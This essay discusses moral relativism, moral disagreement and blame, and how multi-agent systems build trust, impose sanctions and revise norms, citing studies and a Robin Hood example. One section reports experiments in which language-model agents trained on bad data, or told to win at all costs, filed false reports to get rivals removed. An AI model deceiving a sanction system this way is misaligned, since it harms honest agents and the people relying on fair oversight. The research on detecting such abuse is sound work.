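In *Moral Relativism Defended* (1975), Harman argued for relativism from the way we use words like "ought". His argument covers only what he calls inner judgements, which are judgements that someone ought or ought not to have done something, or that it was right or wrong of them to do it. He thinks these judgements imply that the agent has reasons to act accordingly.

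In *Harman's Moral Relativism*, Lomasky discusses Harman's example of an employee of Murder, Incorporated who has orders to kill a bank manager named Ortcutt and cares nothing for anyone outside the gang. We can call him a loathsome criminal and ask the police to catch him, but Harman considers it a misuse of language to say that it would be wrong of him to kill Ortcutt, because our moral considerations carry no weight with him. Harman has asked students a similar question about the invulnerable Martians described in *Relativism Truth and Testing*, who don't care about human beings and have no reason to refrain from harming them.

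On this view, it matters whether Little John cares about the miller's children at all. If Little John pities them but thinks the treason matters more, Robin can say Little John ought not to have burned the house. If he feels nothing for them, and clearer thinking would not change that, Robin can only call him dangerous and throw him out of the band. The more indifferent Little John is, the harder it is to say he acted wrongly, which seems backwards.

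Lomasky argues that telling the gangster he ought not to kill Ortcutt is pointless but makes sense. Telling a car that it ought not to have hit a pedestrian would be senseless, but if we told the gangster that he ought to get on with killing Ortcutt, he would understand and probably agree. If that sentence makes sense, its denial should too. The denial can even be useful if we say it to someone else, such as a troubled Kantian who thinks the gangster should keep his promise to kill Ortcutt. Lyons similarly suggests that we may hold back from condemning people because we can't influence them, or because it seems unfair to judge them by standards they don't share.

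Harman has a further argument that these points about language don't answer. MIT OpenCourseWare summarises it in three steps. If someone has a moral duty, they have a reason to do it. If they have a reason, they would act on it if they reasoned correctly. But people who reason correctly may still be moved by different moral principles, so they have different duties. To resist this argument, Robin has to reject one of the steps. He might say that the children's innocence gave Little John a reason to spare them, even if correct reasoning would never have led him to act on it.

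### Judging by the judge's standard

Robin could instead rely on the norms of his own group. Under what Lyons calls appraiser's-group relativism, a moral judgement is valid if and only if it accords with the norms of the group of the person making it. Robin can then condemn the burning whatever Little John's group thinks. But suppose Alan, whose village holds families responsible for treason, approves of it. Alan's judgement is valid too, so the burning seems to be both wrong and not wrong.

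A relativist could claim that both men's judgements are justified without claiming that both are true. Two people with different evidence can both be justified in their forecasts even if they disagree about whether it will rain tomorrow. This removes the contradiction, but it leaves open that one of the forecasts is false. A relativist who denies that moral judgements can be true or false has to explain what it means to justify one. Lyons doubts that this can be done, because we usually justify a judgement by showing that it looks true from the person's point of view.

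A second way out is that Robin and Alan mean different things. Robin means that the burning violates his group's norms, and Alan means that it doesn't violate his own group's norms. Harman compares moral judgements with judgements of height. George may be tall for a man without being tall for a basketball player, and it makes no sense to ask whether he is tall without comparing him to some group. But if moral judgements work like this, Robin and Alan are confused when they think they disagree. If they both condemned the burning, they wouldn't be agreeing either.

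The programs of Cointe and colleagues work this way. Robin's program can return "unethical" and Little John's "ethical" for the same act without contradiction, because each verdict is relative to the judge's standard. This avoids the logical problem, but neither program's verdict can show that the other's standard is mistaken.

Relativists may reply that Robin and Alan still disagree in attitude, since one is against the burning and the other is for it. Lyons answers that moral attitudes depend on moral beliefs. If Robin believes only that the burning violates his group's norms, Alan can accept that too, so it is unclear why their attitudes should conflict.

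Velleman's *Foundations for Moral Relativism* argues that people can disagree in practice without disagreeing about the truth of any statement. The Kikuyu and the Mbuti disagree about whether to circumcise young women, but on this view "wrong for the Mbuti" and "permissible for the Kikuyu" can both be true. Velleman then has to explain why a local custom should guide anyone's conduct, and he does so by comparing moral judgements with directions. A lost walker can follow "straight ahead" because he hears it from where he is standing. Similarly, "wrong" guides action when an Mbuti says it to other Mbuti, but "wrong for the Mbuti" doesn't, even though both express the same fact.

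This helps explain how Robin's morality can guide Robin, but it gives Little John no reason to accept Robin's verdict unless he already shares that morality.

### If the moral facts decide

Moral realists hold that the burning was right or wrong whatever Robin, Little John or their groups think. We often talk this way about simple cases. Most people who condemn torturing an animal for fun don't mean only that it is wrong by their own standards. On this view, if it is wrong to punish children for their father's treason, Little John did wrong even if the whole band approved.

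Realism also allows both men to be mistaken. Robin thinks that only the miller deserved punishment, but perhaps the miller did nothing wrong by reporting a gang of robbers to the Sheriff.

Critics ask how anyone could find out what the moral facts are. Robin and Little John can settle a dispute about Peter's wealth by looking in his purse, but no similar observation seems to settle whether collective punishment is wrong. Realists reply that people can know mathematical truths without seeing numbers, and that self-interest and false beliefs about the world explain much of our moral disagreement. But mathematicians can end an argument with a proof, and it is hard to point to anything that does this in ethics.

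Even if realism is true, Robin can't compare his verdict directly with the moral facts, so he has to use his own standard as his best estimate of them. Because that estimate could be wrong, Little John's opposing view may be evidence against it. But if right and wrong depend only on the judge's own norms, Little John's view is no more evidence against Robin's standard than the French driving on the right is evidence that the English should.

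### When disagreement should make a judge less sure

David Christensen discusses a simpler case in *Epistemology of Disagreement* (2007). Two friends who are equally good at arithmetic divide a restaurant bill in their heads. One calculates that each person owes $43, and the other gets $45. Philosophers call such people epistemic peers, which roughly means that each is as likely as the other to be right about the question. Christensen thinks each friend should become much less confident in their own answer and treat the two answers as about equally likely. Adam Elga reaches a similar conclusion in *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007).

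Suppose Robin and Little John each answer 80% of yes-or-no moral questions correctly, and make their mistakes independently. When they disagree, each has a 50% chance of being right. If Little John is right only 60% of the time, Robin's chance rises to about 73%, or 0.8 × 0.4 / (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6). Now suppose Little John is right 80% of the time again, and a third, equally reliable person sides with him. Robin's chance falls to 20% if that person reached the answer independently, but stays at 50% if they only repeated what Little John told them. A judge should therefore find out where people got their opinions before counting how many disagree with it.

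Identifying a moral peer is harder. Robin can check someone's arithmetic with a calculator, but he has no answer key for moral questions. Counting how many of Little John's acts conform to Robin's ethics won't help, because that measures how much the two men agree. Elga describes two friends, Ann and Beth, who disagree about abortion. Ann thinks Beth is also wrong about most related questions, so she doesn't regard Beth as a peer on abortion and need not give Beth's view equal weight.

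This seems reasonable from Ann's point of view, but Beth can dismiss Ann in the same way. Christensen argues that we should assess the other person without relying on the reasoning that is in dispute. Robin could ask whether Little John knows the facts, reasons consistently, and stands to gain from his answer. This would give Robin some independent evidence, but a well-informed and consistent person can still have terrible values.

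Robin also doesn't have to treat every disagreement alike. If one diner said that each person's share was $450, more than the whole bill, the other could reasonably conclude that the friend had miscalculated. Similarly, Robin may be much surer that children shouldn't suffer for their father's treason than he is of Little John's judgement. He should probably be more willing to reconsider whether it is right to rob the rich, especially since he enjoys robbing them.

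### Codes that come with a role

Groups can avoid some of these disputes by adopting a code. Boissier and colleagues define collective ethics as a set of moral rules and ethical principles that guides joint action. An organisation can write these down, or they can emerge from how its members behave. A code can also apply to a role. Boissier and colleagues suggest that a team of emergency robots might follow a medical code, and that only agents that comply could see certain patient data. A doctor who reveals a patient's secret can't excuse herself by saying she cares little about privacy, because she accepted the rule when she took the job.

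If the Merry Men have a rule against harming children, and Little John accepted it when he joined, Robin can accuse him of breaking it without first settling the dispute between moral relativists and realists. Chopra and Singh (2018), in *Sociotechnical Systems and Ethics in the Large*, recommend this approach for systems in which people, organisations and machines work together. They call the norms of such a system its "objective ethics" for practical purposes. They point out that driving schools teach pupils to keep their hands on the wheel rather than to resolve grand moral dilemmas.

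The code itself can still be bad. Chopra and Singh call a system ethical from the point of view of certain values if its outcomes align with those values. Two systems can therefore each be ethical by their own values and unethical by the other's, so the question of whose standard counts also arises for whole systems. Chopra and Singh apply this idea to Jean Valjean, who steals bread for his sister's starving family in *Les Misérables*. They fault the French society of the novel for leaving him with only unethical choices, and don't pass judgement on Valjean himself.

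A code also has less authority over people who had no say in it. Nallur and Collier, in *Ethics by Agreement in Multi-agent Software Systems*, propose that artificial agents negotiate their own code. The agents would play a series of different games, recognise one another from one game to the next, predict the consequences of their actions, and propose rules for others to accept or reject. A rule that lasted through repeated games would become part of the code. The paper describes work in progress and reports no results.

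Negotiation may produce a code that favours the powerful. Harman thought that morality grew out of implicit bargaining, and used this to explain why we treat the duty not to harm people as stronger than the duty to help them. Everyone benefits from a ban on harm, he argued, but the rich and strong would reject a strong duty to help. Lomasky cites Christopher New's objection that someone strong but poor may do better without a ban on harm, because he could rob someone rich but weak. Both arguments assume that what people agree to depends on what they stand to gain or lose. The miller's children can neither help the outlaws nor threaten them, so they would have little influence on the outlaws' code.

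Members of a group may also disagree with its code. In an example from Boissier and colleagues, Friar Tuck considers all stealing immoral but joins the Merry Men. He could make an exception for the band's thefts, set his own ethics aside for a while, or do only what both standards allow, such as giving to the poor. The Sheriff may think worse of him as soon as he joins, without seeing him do anything new. If Tuck only gives to the poor, the Sheriff is judging him for other people's thefts.

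### Combining several people's norms

Sometimes several parties have a legitimate interest in what an agent does but hold different norms. Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre (2018), in *Building Jiminy Cricket*, describe a smart home that detects a teenager smoking marijuana where this is illegal. It can do nothing, tell the parents, or tell both the parents and the police. The parents want to know and to handle it themselves. The manufacturer wants to protect its customers' privacy unless the law requires a report. The law requires the house to tell the police.

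The proposed system turns these norms into arguments that can attack one another, as in Bench-Capon's frameworks. The teenager argues that the legal rule doesn't apply to medical use, but this argument fails because the house has detected that the use is recreational. That leaves one set of arguments for telling the police and one against. The system chooses between them using a ranking of values, with legality first, followed by responsibility, privacy, autonomy, being good to customers, and health.

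| | Tell the police | Don't tell the police |
|---|---|---|
| Supported by | The law | The parents and the manufacturer |
| Values promoted | Legality, health | Responsibility, privacy, autonomy, being good to customers, health |
| Result under the "democratic" principle | Preferred | Rejected |
| Result under the "elitist" principle | Tied | Tied |

Under the democratic principle, one set of values ranks above another if, for every value in the second set, the first has one at least as important, and the reverse isn't true. Legality outranks every value on the other side, so the house tells the police. Despite the principle's name, one top value can outweigh any number of lower ones. The elitist principle, as usually defined, compares the least important value in each set. Health is the least important in both, so they tie. The paper's printed formula reverses this comparison, but its reported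 result fits the usual definition.

The stakeholders can therefore agree on the facts, the norms and the ranking and still get different answers if they apply the ranking differently. The ranking itself matters even more. If the parents could put autonomy first, the democratic principle would keep the police out. Liao and colleagues assume that someone supplies the ranking, and they expect this to be certification authorities, though users might set the order for less critical systems. They leave open how to choose a ranking when the stakeholders disagree about it, and how to treat everyone fairly when a stakeholder who submits norms last, after seeing everyone else's, may have an advantage.

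Liao, Pardo and colleagues (2023), in *The Jiminy Advisor*, argue that no stakeholder should define morality alone. Their system first checks whether the existing arguments settle the dilemma. If they don't, it combines the stakeholders' norms. In the smart home, for example, the manufacturer's exception for legally required reports could combine with the law's requirement to produce a new argument for telling the police. If that also fails, the system uses rules about which stakeholder takes priority in that context. Someone still has to write those rules, and the system can end with a tie.

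The stakeholders don't take part in the debate. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* explains that an agent may have to decide in real time, so a symbolic model of each stakeholder's norms has to represent them. The parents may find that the house has applied their rule to a case they never considered. People also interpret written rules differently, just as the AI judges disagreed about whether a rule on accuracy covers omissions. A shared code can settle which rules apply, but the parties may still need someone with the authority to interpret those rules.

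### What makes an agent's conduct moral at all

Norms need not be moral, so an agent that obeys a code may not be acting morally. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* says that researchers in normative multi-agent systems often avoid this problem by stipulating that their norms are moral and then calling compliance moral. This gives them a clear test, but it doesn't work for an agent that learns from rewards and has no stipulated norms.

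The paper argues that we can call an agent's behaviour moral only if we can describe it in moral categories, such as morally right or morally good. These categories are separate from self-interest, because what is best for an agent may be morally wrong. For a learning agent, the paper suggests a separate reward function for morality. An act or policy can then be morally good or right by that function, regardless of the ordinary reward it earns.

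One system that fails this test learned to play Pac-Man without eating ghosts, even though eating them earns points. Its designers derived a second set of rewards from demonstrations of the desired behaviour. But these rewards mixed the ordinary aims of the game with a penalty for eating ghosts, so no part of the system represented morality separately. The paper concludes that there is no principled basis for calling the system's restraint moral.

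Another system does have a separate ethical function. Its agent doesn't know whether it is ethical to bake a cake for three people or to kill them, so it asks a companion. In one possible state of its world, killing them earns the highest ethical reward, so by the paper's analysis it is the morally best act in that state. The test therefore shows whether moral terms apply to an agent's conduct, but not whether its morality is good.

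The paper distinguishes right acts from fitting responses, which "get things right", so a right act may still not be a fitting response. Someone who donates to Doctors Without Borders because people are dying responds fittingly, but someone who donates the same amount because most doctors have brown eyes does not.

If Little John were a learning agent with no separate moral function, he would have no moral standard of his own for Robin to accuse him of violating. Robin could still condemn the burning by Robin's standard.

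### Wrong but not to blame

If Robin decides that the burning was wrong, he still has to decide whether to blame Little John for it. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* treats blame as a separate category from right and wrong. Chopra and Singh separate blame from accountability, which is having to explain one's conduct to someone entitled to ask. In one of their examples, a lender's algorithm turns down creditworthy black applicants, although it doesn't use race. The regulator can demand an explanation. If it finds that the lender broke no lending rule, was not negligent and could not have known this would happen, it clears the lender of wrongdoing. The applicants were still denied loans, so the regulator may change the rules.

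Many people think ignorance of the facts excuses someone, at least if they took reasonable care. If Little John had thought the house was an empty barn, Robin would probably not blame him for making the children homeless. Philosophers disagree about whether ignorance of morality also excuses someone like Little John, who knew what he was burning but sincerely thought it was right to burn it.

Michael Zimmerman, in *Moral Responsibility and Ignorance* (1997), and Gideon Rosen, in *Skepticism about Moral Responsibility* (2004), argue that not knowing an act is wrong often excuses the person who does it. On their view, Little John is to blame for the burning only if he is to blame for not knowing that it was wrong. He is to blame for that only if he did something earlier that led to his ignorance, such as refusing to listen to people who disagreed. If he didn't know that refusing was wrong either,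 we have to look for a still earlier fault, and so on until we find something he did while knowing it was wrong. Rosen thinks we can rarely be confident of finding such an act, so we can rarely be confident that anyone is blameworthy.

This would excuse many people who do terrible things with a clear conscience. Rosen accepts that the conclusion is sceptical. His supporters can say that it seems unfair to blame someone for doing what he believed was his duty if he never had good reason to doubt it.

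Elizabeth Harman disagrees in *Does Moral Ignorance Exculpate?* (2011). She argues that people can be blameworthy because they don't care enough about what matters morally, even if they sincerely think they are doing right. Someone who believes a house is empty may still care deeply about children, but Little John knew there were children in the house and thought their home mattered less than punishing their father. On her view, his false moral belief may show that he cares too little about them, and so doesn't excuse him.

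Elizabeth Harman's view fits our reaction to contented wrongdoers better, but it requires a standard for how much someone ought to care. Little John may say that he cares about the children exactly as much as a traitor's children deserve. Robin also needs different evidence for each view. He has to find out how Little John came to believe his rule and whether he ignored any warnings to apply Rosen's, and how much the children weighed in the decision to apply Harman's. An artificial agent that received a bad rule from its designer did nothing to acquire it, so on Rosen's view any blame for the rule would fall on someone else, such as the designer.

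Judges also differ in how much they care about an agent's state of mind. In *Small-Scale Societies Exhibit Fundamental Variation in the Role of Intentions in Moral Judgment* (2016), Barrett and colleagues asked 322 people in ten societies to judge stories about wrongdoing, such as theft and physical harm. Eight of the societies were small-scale groups of hunter-gatherers, herders or small farmers, and the others were Los Angeles and a Ukrainian village. People in every society took intentions and circumstances into account to some degree, but intentions mattered a great deal in Los Angeles and very little on the Fijian island of Yasawa. Two observers could therefore agree on what Little John did, why he did it and which rule he broke, and still disagree about how harshly to judge him.

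The standard can also depend on the kind of agent being judged. *Sacrifice One for the Good of Many?* (Malle and co-workers, 2015), cited by Liao and colleagues, reports two online experiments with 316 participants in total. Participants read about a runaway train that would kill four miners unless someone diverted it towards a single miner. The decision fell to a human repairman in some versions and to a robot in others. People expected the robot more strongly to sacrifice one miner to save four, and blamed it more than the human if it didn't. A judge should therefore check that it is holding a robot and a person to the same standard before concluding that the robot has worse values.

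## Whether to trust, sanction or change the standard

Robin usually has to respond to Little John before he knows for certain why Little John gave to Peter. He can keep trusting Little John with the band's money or stop. He can punish him, let the matter drop, ask more questions, or change the rule Little John seems to have broken. Each response is a mistake in some of the possible cases. If Little John thought Peter was poor, punishing him hurts someone who meant well and doesn't correct his mistake about Peter's purse. If he favoured a friend against his own rules, telling him about the purse achieves nothing, because he already knows. If the rule itself is bad, enforcing it well makes things worse.

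### Turning verdicts into trust

Boissier and colleagues treat trust as a disposition to cooperate with another agent, for example by delegating a task or sharing information. The judge starts from EC+ and EC−, its sets of the other agent's conforming and non-conforming acts. It gives each act a weight, which can reflect how recent the act was or how serious its consequences were, and calculates a score:

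score = total weight of the acts in EC+ ÷ total weight of all the acts judged

The judge converts this score into a label of "improper", "neutral" or "congruent", which is its ethical image of the other agent. It then uses another function to determine whether the image is good enough for trust.

A moral image works the same way but covers only a chosen set of moral rules, such as those about honesty. It also has a moral threshold for how good an act must be to count as conforming. A judge has one ethical image of another agent but can have many moral images, so it can trust a companion to tell the truth but not to handle money.

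Trust can also affect the judge's own duties. In one example, the judge holds that it is immoral to be dishonest with an agent it trusts to be honest. If a low score wrongly makes the judge distrust an honest agent, the judge loses that reason to be honest with it.

Boissier and colleagues tried the model in a simulated market where programs trade shares and currencies. Some traders place random orders to imitate the noise of a real market. The others run the full ethical process, with values and moral rules about the environment. After each trade, the agents update their images of the traders involved, giving all acts equal weight. Using arbitrary cut-offs, they classify a score below 0.4 as improper, a score from 0.4 up to 0.6 as neutral, and anything higher as congruent.

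The simulation had three groups of ethical agents, each with a different theory of the good, and one of these agents judged the rest. Agents with the judge's ethics stayed at similar scores. Most other agents' scores drifted slowly towards a value that depended on what they traded. But some random traders stayed at exactly 0 or 1 because they traded only assets the judge considered entirely bad or entirely good.

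So a trader could earn a perfect ethical score by placing random orders. The judge would be right to expect more good trades from it, but only until someone gave it different shares to trade. The ethical traders with low scores were acting on their own principles.

### Two traders who both score 0.3

Suppose a judge who cares about the environment watches Vera and Walter make ten trades each. Three of each trader's trades conform to the judge's ethics, so both score 0.3 and the judge labels both improper. The judge then finds out what each trader believes and values, and scores the trades again by the trader's own standard. Vera cares about how companies treat their workers and is indifferent to pollution. All ten of her trades meet her standard, so she scores 1.0. Walter shares the judge's environmental standard but meets it in only three of his ten trades, so he scores 0.3 again.

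If the judge only wants to predict whether the next trade will be green, and conditions stay the same, the difference doesn't matter. The best guess is about 0.3 for both traders, and the judge shouldn't let either of them run a green fund unsupervised.

The difference matters if the judge can change the conditions. Vera acts on her principles, so if those include keeping agreements, the judge could offer her a contract to buy only green shares. Walter already accepts that rule but breaks it, so he probably needs supervision as well as a contract. The judge could also give Vera work on which their standards agree, such as checking whether a factory pays its staff properly. A moral image limited to rules about workers would show that she is reliable in that kind of work.

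A perfect score by one's own standard can also mean very little. A trader who thinks everything is permitted will score 1.0 whatever he does. An agent that follows a cruel standard is more dangerous than one that often breaks it. Before trusting Vera, the judge needs to know both what her standard requires and permits in the job and how closely she follows it.

### Tolerance and forgiveness

Judging is itself an act, so an agent can have moral rules about how to judge. In Boissier and colleagues' model, a tolerant judge uses a low moral threshold until it has seen enough of another agent's acts. For example, it might at first count only plainly immoral acts against the other agent and let neutral ones pass.

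Waiting to see more acts reduces the chance of misjudging an agent that usually conforms. Suppose an agent conforms 80% of the time. After three acts, there is about a 10% chance that no more than one has conformed, which would make its image improper. After ten acts, the chance of an improper image is less than 0.1%. But waiting also lets a real wrongdoer get away with more at the start, so tolerance makes most sense when early mistakes do little damage.

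They model forgiveness as giving more weight to recent acts. Suppose an agent's first seven acts violate the judge's ethics and its last three conform. With equal weights, the agent scores 0.3. If the weights rise from 1 for the oldest act to 10 for the newest, it scores 27/55, or 0.49, which is neutral. If each act counts twice as much as the one before, it scores 0.88, which is congruent.

The same weights can heavily penalise an agent with a good record for a single lapse. If each act counts twice as much as the one before, an agent that does nine good acts and then lapses once sees its score fall from 1.0 to 0.50. A judge that wants to be forgiving should perhaps give less weight to old offences but not to old good deeds.

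Forgiveness is also a poor way to deal with a misunderstanding. If Robin learns that Little John believed the people who received his early gifts were poor, Robin should judge those gifts again rather than wait for them to count less over time.

### Punish, ignore or inquire

Trust builds up over many acts, but sometimes a judge has to respond to a single one. Suppose that punishing an innocent agent costs 6, ignoring a wrongdoer costs 10, and an inquiry costs 1 and always finds the truth. Punishing a wrongdoer and leaving an innocent agent alone cost nothing. These numbers are only illustrative. If p is the probability that the agent did wrong, the expected costs are:

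- Punish: 6 × (1 − p)
- Ignore: 10 × p
- Inquire: 1

Punishing and ignoring have the same expected loss when 6 − 6p = 10p, so p = 0.375. Above that probability, punishing is better than ignoring. But at 0.375 each has an expected loss of 3.75, and an inquiry has a much smaller one. Inquiry is better than ignoring when p is above 0.1, and better than punishing when p is below 5/6 (about 0.83).

| Probability of wrongdoing | Punish | Ignore | Inquire | Best response |
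|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5.7 | 0.5 | 1 | Ignore |
| 0.30 | 4.2 | 3.0 | 1 | Inquire |
| 0.50 | 3.0 | 5.0 | 1 | Inquire |
| 0.90 | 0.6 | 9.0 | 1 | Punish |

Real inquiries are sometimes wrong. If this one gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, whether or not the agent is guilty, its expected loss is 1 + 0.1 × 10p + 0.1 × 6(1 − p) = 1.6 + 0.4p. It is then the best choice only when p is between about 0.17 and 0.69. If the loss from holding an inquiry is more than 3.75, it is never worth holding, even if it is always right.

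The probability of wrongdoing also depends on whose standard Robin applies. After Little John's second gift to Peter, Robin put the probability of generosity at 0.53 and of favouritism at 0.36. If Robin counts only a breach of Little John's own standard as wrong, the probability of wrongdoing is 0.36 and he should inquire, or let the matter drop if he has no time to. If he also condemns giving to the rich out of generosity, the probability rises to 0.89 and he should punish Little John straight away.

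Designers can build some of this caution into a system's rules. In *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions*, Yan, Nardin and colleagues (2024) separate deciding to sanction an agent from finding that it broke a norm. In their example, an agent has three seconds to complete a task. If it fails, a second rule fines it unless it is in an emergency. Another agent then has two seconds to collect the fine, and the system removes that agent if it doesn't.

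The exemption applies only if the program has a record of the emergency. An agent with a good excuse that nobody recorded still has to pay the fine. This is one reason for agents to disclose their circumstances, as the agents with ringing phones did.

### Sanctions among language-model agents

So far we have assumed that the judge wants the right answer, but many of the accusers in Ye and Steinhardt's experiments had something to gain from a false report. Over 15 rounds, agents advertised products on social media, competed as chatbot services, or fished in a shared lake. In the first two settings, an agent gains when any competitor is removed, guilty or not, and models trained on bad data filed many false reports. In the fishing setting, agents that overfish deplete the stock for everyone, and such models filed mostly accurate reports. A judge should therefore consider what an accuser stands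 to gain before deciding how likely the accusation is to be true.

By contrast, bad actors that the researchers had told to win at all costs made so many false reports in the fishing setting that most agents were gone within three rounds.

Ye and Steinhardt compared the simplest mechanism, which removes every agent that anyone reports, with four alternatives:

- Checked: a small language model compares the accused agent's recent acts with the norms, and removes the agent only if it finds a clear violation.
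- Backfire: this adds a penalty for the reporter, whom the mechanism removes if the check rejects the report.
- RepVote: each agent has a reputation as a reporter, and a check takes place only when the reports against an agent carry enough reputation between them.
- EscRepVote: this is RepVote with a penalty that grows with each false report.

In RepVote, an agent with v accurate and f false reports has a reputation of (2 + v) / (3 + v + f). A new agent starts at 2/3, just enough for it to trigger a check by itself. One false report lowers this to 1/2, and two accurate reports restore it. An agent can therefore lie in nearly a third of its reports without losing its influence. EscRepVote counts the first false report as 3, the second as 6, the third as 9, and so on, so an agent needs six accurate reports to make up for the first and twelve more to make up for the second.

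The table shows how well each mechanism separated offenders from compliant agents when the bad actors were models trained on bad data. A score of 1 means the mechanism did no better than removing agents at random, and higher scores are better.

| Mechanism | Social media | Chatbots | Fishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove everyone reported | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 |
| Checked | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 |
| Backfire | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 |
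| RepVote | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 |
| EscRepVote | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 |

EscRepVote came first or second in eleven of the twelve combinations of setting and type of bad actor. Backfire did best when the researchers explicitly told bad actors to abuse the reporting system, because their false reports exposed them. But Backfire also removed honest agents who made mistaken reports, which helps explain why it did worse than chance among the chatbots.

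Better mechanisms reduced wrongful sanctions but did not eliminate them. When both removed offenders at the same rate, the best mechanism removed about half as many compliant agents as the simplest. These rates depend on another language model's labels for who had broken a norm. Those labels matched a more expensive judge's for 81–89% of agents, and the errors were mostly missed violations, so some of the reports counted as false may have been true.

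EscRepVote could also become unfair to honest reporters over a longer period. Under its formula, an agent that makes an honest mistake in one report out of ten has a reputation of about 0.36 after 100 reports and 0.06 after 1,000. The growing penalty stops liars from rebuilding their reputations, but it applies equally to honest mistakes.

None of the mechanisms includes asking the accused agent for its reasons, so they remove an agent that misunderstood a norm as well as one that deliberately broke it. Ye and Steinhardt suggest that milder penalties, such as temporary suspension, would reduce the harm from wrongful sanctions but might deter fewer violations. In the earlier calculation, if the harm of punishing an innocent agent fell from 6 to 2, punishing would be better than ignoring when the probability of wrongdoing was above about 0.17, instead of 0.375.

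### When the norm is the problem

Sometimes agents break a norm and the system works better as a result. In *Runtime Norm Revision using Bayesian Networks*, Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz describe a program that looks for such norms and revises them. Their example is a city where the goals are short journeys and few accidents. The city can require self-driving cars to follow routes from a central navigation service and junctions to use particular kinds of traffic lights or priority signs.

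The program records whether agents obeyed or violated each norm, or whether the norm was switched off, and whether the city met its goals. It uses a Bayesian network, a model of how the probabilities of several variables depend on one another, to estimate how likely the city is to meet its goals in each case. It makes separate estimates for day and night and for normal and extreme weather. If the city meets its goals too rarely, the program finds the context with the worst results and examines the norms there:

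1. If the city does better with a norm switched off than in force, the program suggests dropping or relaxing it.
2. Otherwise, if the city does better when agents violate the norm than when they obey it, the program suggests relaxing it.
3. If the city does better when agents obey, the program asks whether violation or obedience is the likelier explanation of the city's failures. If it is violation, the program suggests strengthening or replacing the norm. If it is obedience, it suggests leaving the norm alone or strengthening it.

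Suppose that in bad weather the city meets its goals 40% of the time without a rule about routes, 45% of the time when cars obey the rule, and 70% of the time when they ignore it. The city does better with the rule than without it, but does best when cars ignore it, so the program suggests relaxing the rule.

This could be a mistake, because the network measures correlation. Perhaps cars ignore the recommended routes mainly when the roads are empty and any route is quick. The program accounts for the time of day and the weather, but anything it doesn't record can distort its results. It may then attribute the effects of traffic to a good norm, much as Robin may attribute a mistake about Peter's purse to Little John's values.

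Dell'Anna and colleagues tested the program in a simulation of the German city of Eichstädt, with 450 streets and 1,200 junctions. They used 84 combinations of norms and contexts and counted how many revisions a search needed to reach an acceptable one.

| Acceptable combinations | Average revisions using the network | Average revisions without it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 84 | 72.3 | 77.1 |
| 8 of 84 | 8.5 | 22.4 |
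| 15 of 84 | 1.9 | 15.5 |

The network helped a great deal when several solutions were acceptable, but very little when only two were. Even those two gave the city only about a 54% chance of meeting its goals, so none of the available norms was enough.

### Changing the fine instead of the norm

A norm can also fail because of its penalty. *Runtime Revision of Norms and Sanctions based on Agent Preferences* (Dell’Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz, 2019) simulates a ring road with a speed limit and fines of 0 to 3 units. Some drivers were cautious. The others wanted to drive fast and would pay a fine of at most 0, 1 or 2 units to do so. A fine of 3 would therefore make everyone willing to obey.

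Full obedience was not always best. In a simulation with mostly cautious drivers and a speed limit of 3 metres per second, only 10 of the 256 possible combinations of fines were acceptable, and all ten involved some speeding in three of the four traffic conditions. A judge who treated every speeding driver as a threat to the system would have been wrong.

The better of their two methods estimates how much the violation rate needs to change. Suppose the system meets its goals 80% of the time when drivers break the limit and 40% of the time when they obey it. If a quarter of drivers break it, the system meets its goals 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.4, or 50%, of the time. To reach 70%, the violation rate has to rise by 0.2 / (0.8 − 0.4) = 0.5, to three quarters. The program then looks for a fine that would produce roughly this rate.

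The estimate assumes that breaking the limit stays just as helpful when many more drivers do it, which may be false on a crowded road. So the program monitors the results and revises the fine again if necessary. This method needed 5 steps on average to find an acceptable combination. The simpler method, which uses the data only to decide whether to encourage or discourage violations, needed 15, and searches that ignored the data needed 92.

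A fine that produces the right amount of speeding may still be unfair. With a fine of 2 units, only the drivers willing to pay the most have a reason to speed. The program's goals cover only journey times and stationary cars, so they don't rule this out.

### Learning a better norm from good and bad trips

Both methods choose among norms or fines that someone has already listed. *Data-Driven Revision of Conditional Norms in Multi-Agent Systems* (Dell'Anna, Alechina and colleagues, 2022) presents a program that writes new norms. It works with prohibitions that have a starting condition and an end point, such as a ban on driving faster than 70 km/h from the second kilometre of a highway to the seventh.

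The program receives a record of each vehicle's trip, labelled good if the trip served the system's goals and bad if it didn't. A good trip that breaks the norm counts as an error in the norm, as does a bad trip that complies with it. The program creates variations on the norm by broadening or narrowing its parts, using speeds and positions from the recorded trips, and picks the most accurate one. It doesn't search for a perfect norm, because deciding whether one exists is NP-complete.

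In the main experiment, cars and trucks drove along a simulated ten-kilometre highway. Three quarters of the drivers always tried to obey the speed norm, and the rest ignored it. A trip was good if it took less than 450 seconds and the vehicle's carbon dioxide emissions never reached 100 grams per second. Dell’Anna and colleagues ran 100 simulations of 1,500 vehicles, each with a randomly chosen norm. On average, the trips divided as follows, with rounding:

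| | Complied with the norm | Broke the norm |
|---|---|---|
| Good trip | 50% | 3% |
| Bad trip | 44% | 4% |

By the system's own goals, nearly half of the violations were good trips, but a much bigger problem was that the norms allowed so many bad trips. The original norms classified 54% of trips correctly. Accuracy rose to 78% when the program could change the norms in any direction, mostly because the new norms forbade more of the bad trips. It rose to just 56% when the program could only relax them.

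Accuracy improved much less, from 50% to 59%, on new trips from simulations with no norm in force. The program had partly fitted its norms to how people drove under the old ones. This is a serious weakness in a method for changing norms, since drivers may behave differently again once a new norm is in force.

The labels also don't show who was at fault. A trip is labeled bad if it took too long, even if the driver obeyed every rule and got stuck in a traffic jam that others caused. The program can use that trip as evidence about the norm, but a judge shouldn't count it against the driver.

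### Goals that the data cannot test

All three methods take the system's goals as given. In the highway experiment, a trip could count as good if the car was fast enough and kept its emissions low, even if it tailgated all the way. A norm against tailgating would then look mistaken because it forbids a good trip. Dell'Anna and colleagues say that their program treats the labels as the ground truth, wherever they come from.

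Suppose the Merry Men's official goal is to collect as much money as possible, and they have a rule against robbing the poor. Members who break the rule bring in more money, so by that goal the band should relax it. Robin would probably decide that the goal was wrong. If he added a second goal of protecting the poor, the same robberies might show that the rule works well and that the members who break it are the problem. Robin can't work out from the record of robberies which goals the band should have.
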